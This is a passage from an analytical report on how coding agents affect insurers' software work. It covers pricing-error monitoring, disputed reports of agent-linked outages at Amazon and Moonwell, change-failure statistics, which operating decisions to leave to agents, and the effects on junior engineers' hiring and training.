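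The third step can be impossible if the insurer kept only the final price. A customer whose premium was $80 before the discount is owed $9.50, and one whose premium was $105 is owed 50 cents, but the insurer's records show $95 for both. The insurer therefore also needs to keep the premium before the discount, and the floor and discount that applied at the time.

Refunds are even harder to calculate when the promise was vague. If an insurer advertised "up to 10% off" and had no rule for who got how much, ASIC expects it to choose a reasonable basis for the refunds. An agent can recalculate the amounts once somebody has chosen that basis.

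### Monitoring prices

Ordinary monitoring shows whether the pricing engine is running, but an insurer needs other checks to show whether the prices are right. ASIC thinks proper monitoring would have caught the price-floor errors earlier. Three methods are suited to checking prices.

An independent recalculation compares live premiums with the results of a second program. A separate agent could write that program, provided it works from the approved rates and the insurer's promises and never sees the engine's code. Computers can recalculate every premium overnight, but a person may have to read the documents to confirm that, say, a home policy isn't caravan cover, so the insurer checks a sample of them. A random sample of 300 policies has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong policy if 1% are wrong, but only a 26% chance if 0.1% are.

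The insurer can also compare the promised and delivered discounts on each policy, since an average can hide shortfalls. If 9,500 customers receive their full 10% discount and 500 receive only 5% because of the price floor, the average is 9.75%, which a dashboard may round to 10%. ASIC therefore expects insurers to use data on individual policies.

Before a release, the insurer can run both the old and new versions on live quotes. Customers see the old version's price, and a program records the new version's price. For the pet-insurance change, prices should differ only for customers with a pet policy, so any other difference needs an explanation.

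The methods catch different errors:

| Error | Independent recalculation | Promised and delivered discounts | Old and new side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new version applies the floor last | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both versions apply the floor last | Yes | Yes | No |
| Both versions use a wrong risk rating for an area | Only with a separate copy of the approved ratings | No | No |
| Nobody recorded a promise made in an advertisement | No | No | No |

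The last row is a business-rule gap, which recalculation will not reveal. Counting how many customers receive each discount may help with a related problem, where the insurer recorded a promise but the engine never applies it. One Australian insurer tried to check a past promotion and found it had no data on whether customers had taken it up.

Alerts from these checks should go to pricing staff as well as the engineer on call, who may not know whether a $5 difference is a mistake. ASIC expects some small errors to continue, so it plans to judge progress by how long breaches last and how much remediation they require. An insurer could track the same two figures separately for agent-written and human-written changes.

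### Amazon's outages

The most widely reported incidents linked to coding agents happened at Amazon, and the company disputes much of the reporting. In December 2025 a fault interrupted Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud services. The Financial Times blamed changes by Amazon's coding agent Kiro for a 13-hour outage, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. Amazon says a role with the wrong permissions caused the interruption, which affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with manual work. The newspaper also claimed that AI tools had caused at least two such outages, GeekWire reports, but Amazon calls the claim of a second one entirely false.

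The two accounts of the December fault can both be true. An agent may have made the damaging change, and a person's mistake with permissions may have allowed it. In its statement, Amazon doesn't say whether Kiro made the change, but it says it now requires peer review before anyone gets access to production, the live systems that customers use.

In March 2026, Amazon's online store had four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour outage that stopped customers from checking out or seeing prices. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports losses of 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March. The cause is disputed (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going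 back months, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting for which the document was prepared.

Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon accepts that the advice played a part but blames the scale of the damage on its own systems. The claim that AI-written code caused the outages remains an allegation.

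Reports also conflict on the approval rules that followed. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, with two reviews and written documentation for each change. This rule would cover any change to those systems, whether or not the engineer used AI, so it could be consistent with Amazon's denial. It would also be easier to enforce than a rule for AI-assisted changes, because nobody would need to determine how much of a change an agent wrote.

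### A wrong price at Moonwell

The AI's involvement is better documented at Moonwell, a service that lends cryptocurrency against other cryptocurrency held as security. In February 2026, Moonwell released a faulty price calculation for cbETH, a token worth about 1.12 units of the cryptocurrency ether. The program should have multiplied this ratio by the dollar price of ether, but it left out that step and valued each token at $1.12 instead of about $2,200.

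Loans backed by cbETH suddenly appeared to have almost no security, so other users could pay off small amounts of debt and take the tokens. They took 1,096 tokens, worth roughly $2.4 million at the correct price, and left Moonwell with $1.78 million in unrecoverable debt. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that Moonwell's monitoring detected the wrong price and that the service restricted new borrowing. But correcting the price required five days of voting and waiting, so the losses continued despite the quick detection.

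The change record lists Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, which shows that the model contributed to the pull request, but not that it wrote the faulty line or that a person working alone would have avoided the mistake. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) attributes the loss to an AI error in an AI-generated summary. The security auditor who first blamed Claude later said that senior developers could have made the same mistake, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. Moonwell had also lost money to faulty price data twice in the preceding months, and neither account links those losses to AI.

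Protos quotes a commentator who pointed out that no test checked whether the price was plausible. Such a test would have caught an error this large. An insurer should have one too, for example to stop any premium that is less than half of last year's. However, it wouldn't catch a $95 premium that should have been $90, because both prices are plausible. Moonwell's error was also found quickly because strangers could profit from it, whereas nobody outside an insurer profits from finding out that it has overcharged someone else.

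### How often changes fail

Researchers use the change failure rate to judge whether agents make failures more common, since individual incidents can't show this. RedMonk (2025) defines the rate as failed deployments divided by all deployments. A related measure, the rework rate, is the share of deployments that were unplanned and happened because of a problem in production.

The longest-running research comes from DORA, a Google programme unrelated to the EU law of the same name. TechTarget reports that in DORA's 2024 survey, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in the stability of releases and a 1.5% fall in throughput, the rate at which teams deliver software. In 2025, AI use was associated with higher throughput, but often still with lower stability (DORA, 2025). The researchers changed their method between the two surveys, so the sizes of the effects can't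 be compared. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) concludes from nearly 5,000 responses that AI amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses.

The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) says that in DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after adoption. The figure comes from a cost-benefit model, so it is weaker evidence than a measured rate. Even a rise this small matters if the number of changes grows. A team that goes from 100 changes a month at a 5% failure rate to 200 at 6% would go from five failures to 12, more than doubling the incidents that people on call have to handle.

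Some of the increase may be temporary. The same DORA report describes productivity falling over the first one to three months, before output rises (DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026)). Data from CircleCI, which sells tools for automatic testing and release, also show a recovery. Early in the year, CircleCI's *The new reality of software delivery* (2026) found that teams were writing much more code while fewer changes reached production. By August, success rates on the main branch, the shared version of the code that a team releases from, had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken main branches sooner (*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), in CircleCI's newsletter, Confident Commit). These figures cover automatic checks, so they don't show how often customers encountered a fault.

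Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, gives a much more alarming figure in *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*. It reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, to 3.4 times the earlier level. 7ynk3r attributes to DORA what appears to be the same figure, along with a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. If both figures described the same teams, pull requests would have had to fall by more than half, yet Faros reports that each developer merged 16% more. The figures probably come from different groups or different kinds of average, and an insurer shouldn't plan its staffing around them.

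All these measures count only failures that somebody noticed. The "cup" at Insurance Australia Limited would have counted as a successful release for more than five years under the change failure rate. An insurer should therefore reclassify old releases whenever it discovers a pricing error.

### Which operating decisions firms leave to agents

Agents can already do much of the investigation after a failure, as in Anthropic's training-job and data-pipeline cases described earlier. Anthropic chose those cases, so they don't give a success rate. The nearest measured figure is OpenAI's 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs. At that rate, an agent that handled 50 alerts a month would get about ten wrong. The rate for a pricing engine could differ, and repairing a system is harder than monitoring it.

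In Amazon's wiki incident, a tool's plausible diagnosis did harm because it relied on outdated instructions and an engineer acted on it. Written instructions for operations staff need the same upkeep as specifications, particularly if an agent will follow them overnight.

In these examples, firms mostly let agents investigate but have people decide whether to change a live system. Claude left an engineer to decide whether to deploy its pipeline repair. Kiro requests authorisation before taking any action unless the user changes that setting, according to an Amazon spokesperson quoted by PYMNTS. But permission requests protect a system only if somebody reads them, and many developers approve them without close review. Anthropic and Amazon also sell these agents, and insurers may be more cautious than they are.

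An insurer could divide the decisions by what happens if the agent is wrong:

| Decision | Leave it to an agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching logs and proposing a cause | Yes | It changes nothing for customers |
| Pausing a staged release | Yes | Most customers stay on the old version |
| Rolling back the quote screens | Yes, if the team has tested the rollback | Prices stay the same |
| Rolling back the premium calculation | Only with approval from pricing staff | The new version may be the correct one |
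| Deciding who is owed a refund | No | It depends on what the insurer promised |

If a new version corrects the order in which it applies the discount and the floor, premiums near the floor fall and may trigger an alert. As in a migration, an agent that treats the old prices as correct would undo the correction, this time by rolling back the release.

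## Jobs, training and how long these duties stay with people

If agents write an insurer's code and investigate many of its failures, the insurer may need fewer engineers, or different ones. Each change takes fewer hours, so the same amount of software needs fewer people. But each change also costs less, so firms may want more changes. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry's DG Trésor, AI in general has both effects, and the net result is still uncertain.

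### How much extra software would keep engineers busy

In the earlier example, an agent cut the work on the home-and-car discount from 100 hours to 73. The insurer would need 37% more changes to keep its staff as busy as before. Whether it wants that many depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which demand grows when the cost falls by 1%. If h is the new number of hours per change as a fraction of the old, and the cost falls in line with the hours, total hours change by a factor of

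h × h^(−ε) = h^(1 − ε)

With h at 0.73, total hours fall by 15% if the elasticity ε is 0.5, stay the same if it is 1, and rise by 17% if it is 1.5. An insurer with many postponed pricing changes may have a high elasticity at first. That elasticity will probably fall once the insurer has made those changes, because customers and regulators will accept only a limited number of discounts.

Even if the total amount of work stays the same, coding shrinks to about 4% of it. The insurer could keep the same number of staff and still have little work for people who mainly write code, as many engineers do at the start of their careers.

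Some evidence supports the demand effect. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that French firms' employment and sales rose after they adopted AI. Employment grew with some uses, such as IT security, and shrank with others, such as administration. The study covers AI in general, and a firm that grows may be taking customers from its competitors, so the industry as a whole may not grow.

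Firms are less optimistic. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 non-financial firms in early 2026. The firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. They didn't expect their selling prices to fall much, which would limit how much more customers buy.

### Employment by age and experience

Three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), provide the most detailed American evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They used records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5–5 million full-time employees a month, at firms they could follow from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

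Among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Across all ages, employment grew by about 4% in the most exposed group, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

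The 19% gap covers all exposed occupations, including customer service, and the results are similar without computer occupations, so it isn't a figure for software engineers. The gap was already 15% in July 2025, when coding agents were only starting to spread, so earlier AI tools or other causes must explain most of it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. Young people's employment was weakest in occupations where users mostly had Claude do the task for them. At ages 22–25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower with each one-standard-deviation increase in this kind of use. At ages 41–49, more use of Claude as a helper was associated with growth about 2 points higher. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing junior workers' tasks and assisting senior workers, but it is only a correlation.

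### Whether AI is the cause

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and the increase may have led firms to hire less. Remote work may also have made it harder to train young staff, and the pandemic disrupted the education of recent graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each of these factors is likely to affect an occupation. The table compares employment growth among workers aged 22–25 in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, at firms with records since 2018.

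| Adjusted for | Gap in growth (percentage points) | Statistically significant at the usual 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | Yes |
| Interest rates | 17.8 | Yes |
| Remote work | 15.2 | Yes |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9.1 | No |
| All three | 8.0 | No |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, though the measure of interest-rate sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. Adjusting for education narrows the gap much more. If AI mainly replaces what people learn in formal education, this adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and the larger, unadjusted figure is closer to the truth. The adjusted figure is closer if graduates did worse for reasons unrelated to AI.

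The pandemic also distorts the comparison. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, and about 13 of the 30 points they have since lost only reversed that gain. The other 17 left them below where they were before it.

More seriously, ADP's clients may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in ADP's payroll data but 2.2 points in a large government survey, and the margin of error for the survey estimate includes zero. In a summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists add that the discrepancy between the two sources is mostly in education, health care and public administration. The payroll data may therefore be a better guide to private firms such as insurers than the overall discrepancy suggests.

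*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) uses Statistics Canada's monthly household survey. From November 2022 to December 2025, employment in jobs that involve a lot of coding grew by about 15%, compared with 5% in other jobs, though the difference was not statistically significant. Nearly all the growth in coding jobs was among people aged 30–49, whose numbers rose by almost 30%, while the number under 30 was about the same at the end as at the start. The ratio between the two age groups stayed stable in other jobs, so the ageing of the workforce is particular to coding.

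That doesn't show that AI is the cause. Young Canadians had weaker job growth than older ones whether or not AI could do much of their work, and Mehdi and Frenette list immigration, trade tensions with the United States and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom as other possible reasons. TD Economics attributes the slowdown in Canadian labour demand more to the business cycle than to AI. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

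The French pattern is closer to the American one. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

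Comparing firms is another way to look for AI's effect. AI World describes 2025 research by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum covering 285,000 firms. Those that advertised for staff to integrate AI hired far fewer juniors from early 2023, while their senior employment kept growing. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those already planning to hire fewer juniors may be more likely to adopt it.

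Together, these studies make it fairly likely that entering software work is harder for young people than it was in 2022. They are much weaker evidence that coding agents are the cause, and they don't show that engineers as a whole are losing their jobs.

### Pay and regulated employers

Pay has changed less than hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that changes in base pay differed little by age or exposure to AI. After ChatGPT came out, base pay grew somewhat faster for software developers aged 22–25 than for older developers, though the difference later shrank. Firms may have hired fewer of their lowest-paid juniors, which would increase average pay even if no individual's pay rose. The data exclude bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of an engineer's pay.

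None of these figures covers engineers at banks or insurers separately. The gap for young workers in the American data remains when technology firms are excluded, so it isn't confined to companies that sell software. In France, DG Trésor reports that the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT. This suggests that regulation doesn't protect financial staff in general, but it doesn't show which of them lost their jobs.

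Regulation may matter more for particular roles. Mehdi and Frenette use an exposure index that places software engineers among the workers AI is more likely to replace than to assist. In that index, responsibility for outcomes and serious consequences of error make AI more likely to assist workers instead. An engineer who has to vouch for a premium calculation has more responsibility, and their errors have more serious consequences, than one who builds marketing pages, but they get the same score because the index rates the whole occupation.

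### How juniors would learn to judge

Engineers often learn from building or repairing a pricing engine that a minimum premium can cancel out a discount. If agents do that work, junior engineers may never get the experience they need to check it. At the retreat that Thoughtworks reported on, participants in several sessions independently raised the fear that juniors will lose their way of developing good judgement if senior engineers work only with agents.

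Employers seem to value this kind of experience. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found faster employment growth for mid-career and senior workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and mentoring. The same firms may be hiring fewer junior workers, who would be the next to acquire that knowledge.

The consequences of hiring fewer juniors would take years to appear. Suppose an insurer needs 20 senior engineers, two of them leave each year, and a junior takes five years to become senior. If the insurer hires no juniors for three years, it will still have 20 senior engineers after five years but only 14 after eight. It could recruit from competitors, unless they had also stopped hiring juniors. No insurer has much reason to train engineers for the others, so the shortage could affect the whole industry.

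In the maintainability experiments described earlier, people understood or remembered less of their code when AI had done more of the work, which supports part of this concern. But the experiments didn't test whether people would become worse engineers over several years, or whether they could spot a missing business rule.

Agents might also speed up learning. A junior engineer who handles 60 changes a year with an agent sees three times as many cases as one who writes 20 by hand, and can ask about each. This would help if judgement comes mainly from the number of cases people see. It would help less if people develop judgement by finding faults themselves, because an agent usually finds them first.

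Thoughtworks recommends "mob-pairing", where several people work on the same task together, and learning checkpoints during a project. It gives no results for either. An insurer could try more specific exercises:

- A trainee calculates the expected premium for ten awkward customers by hand before the agent writes any code.
- When the engine fails, the trainee proposes a cause before seeing the agent's diagnosis.
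- The trainee investigates an old pricing failure from the original documents, and has to find the promise that the engine broke.

These exercises would slow the work down, so the insurer should check that they are worth the delay. It could plant errors in practice code changes and compare how many the trainees find after six months with how many they found at the start.

### One engineer or several specialists

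Some engineers expect agents to reunite jobs that firms had split up. Di Chiappari complains in *Software Engineering is back* that companies let ready-made frameworks from large technology firms decide how they build software. Those companies could then hire a "React Developer", someone who knows one framework and is easy to replace. If an agent can write code for the framework, that narrow skill is worth less, and one engineer could again cover requirements, design and operations.

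Such an engineer would save a lot of waiting time. Suppose the discount passes between specialists five times and waits two days each time. If one person does enough of the work to remove four of these handovers, the insurer saves eight days, more than twice the 3.6 days it saved by coding ten times as fast in the earlier example.

Alternatively, specialists in specification, testing, security and operations could each supervise agents in their own field. This requires more handovers, but a tester who didn't write the specification may notice that it doesn't say whether the discount or the floor applies first. An engineer who does everything can carry a misunderstanding from the specification into the tests, just as a single agent can. The insurer would also depend heavily on that engineer staying.

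Practitioners at the retreat described something in between, in which pairs or trios supervise large numbers of agents and belong to a group of about ten people that keeps the organisation cohesive. They disagreed about who should own the harness. Shared instructions decay if nobody is responsible for them, but a central harness team could become another department that everyone has to wait for.

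Regulated firms can't give every duty to one engineer. Under the EU's rules on separation of duties, the home-and-car discount needs at least a pricing manager, an engineer and an independent approver. Having two engineers on the same team approve each other's work may not be enough, because the rules require independent functions, not just different people.

Under separation of duties, engineers can't release their own changes, but one engineer could still draft the specification, design the change, direct the agent and monitor the result. That is a much broader job than most large insurers now offer.

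### The argument that the other duties will go next

People once gave coding as an example of work that needed human judgement, and agents took over much of it within about two years. Specification, review and operations also consist largely of reading documents, reasoning about them and using software. If agents keep improving, they will probably take over these duties too, and engineers would supervise them only briefly.

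The clearest trend is in review. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the share of known bugs that Claude missed fell from 52% to 28% between two models released about five months apart. At the same proportional rate, it would fall to about 15% after another five months and 4% after fifteen. Two models are a weak basis for a forecast, and the remaining bugs may be harder to catch. Still, planning a career around catching bugs that an agent misses would be unwise.

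The history of programming tools shows that demand for software can grow a great deal, but not that people will do the extra work. Critics can point out that people have predicted the end of programming before, and that each new tool led to more software and more programmers. But those tools couldn't read a specification, find a fault and decide what to try next.

A better objection is that ability is only one reason people do these duties. An agent may be able to do a task but lack information that the firm holds, or the law may require a person to do it.

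| Duty | Main reason a person does it now | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing gaps in a specification | Ability | Agents that reliably ask when they should |
| Answering questions about what the firm promised | Information | Complete records of promises, which agents can search |
| Making design decisions that are costly to reverse | Ability | Evidence that agents' designs hold up over years of changes |
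| Finding defects in code | Ability, and information about rules outside the code | Better models, and access to the contracts and advertisements |
| Approving a release | Law | A regulator that accepts an agent as an independent approver |
| Diagnosing a failure | Ability, but less each year | Higher success rates on the firm's own systems |
| Deciding who is owed a refund | Information | Records of each promise and of how the firm interprets it |
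| Answering to the regulator | Law | New legislation |

Where people keep a duty because agents lack the ability to do it, that reason could disappear within a few model releases, and firms need to do little except test the new models. An insurer should therefore repeat its own tests with each release.

If only an insurer's pricing staff know that caravan cover doesn't count as home insurance, a better model won't give an agent that fact. The insurer has to write it down or let the agent find it. An agent with access to the pricing department's messages, meetings and staff would learn much of what a new colleague learns. Privacy and confidentiality limit such access, but lack of information isn't a permanent barrier.

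Some decisions don't fit any of the three reasons. Whether the discount should be 10% or 12% depends on how much profit the insurer will give up to keep customers, and no document contains the answer until somebody chooses it. Managers could let an agent choose within limits, much as they already do with junior staff, so this duty stays with people for as long as managers want to keep it.

The law is likely to change most slowly, but it protects few jobs. If 15 of a team's 60 daily changes can alter a price and each takes an hour to approve, two full-time approvers can handle them. A senior manager must also be accountable for the whole system. People could keep these duties for decades while the number of engineers falls sharply.

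This uncertainty affects whom an insurer should hire now. A junior who joins in 2027 might be ready to judge pricing changes in 2032. If agents can do that reliably by then, the insurer will have spent a few salaries on training it didn't need. If they can't, and the insurer has trained nobody, its approvers may not be able to tell whether a price is right. Hiring a few juniors each year is a fairly cheap way to guard against that.
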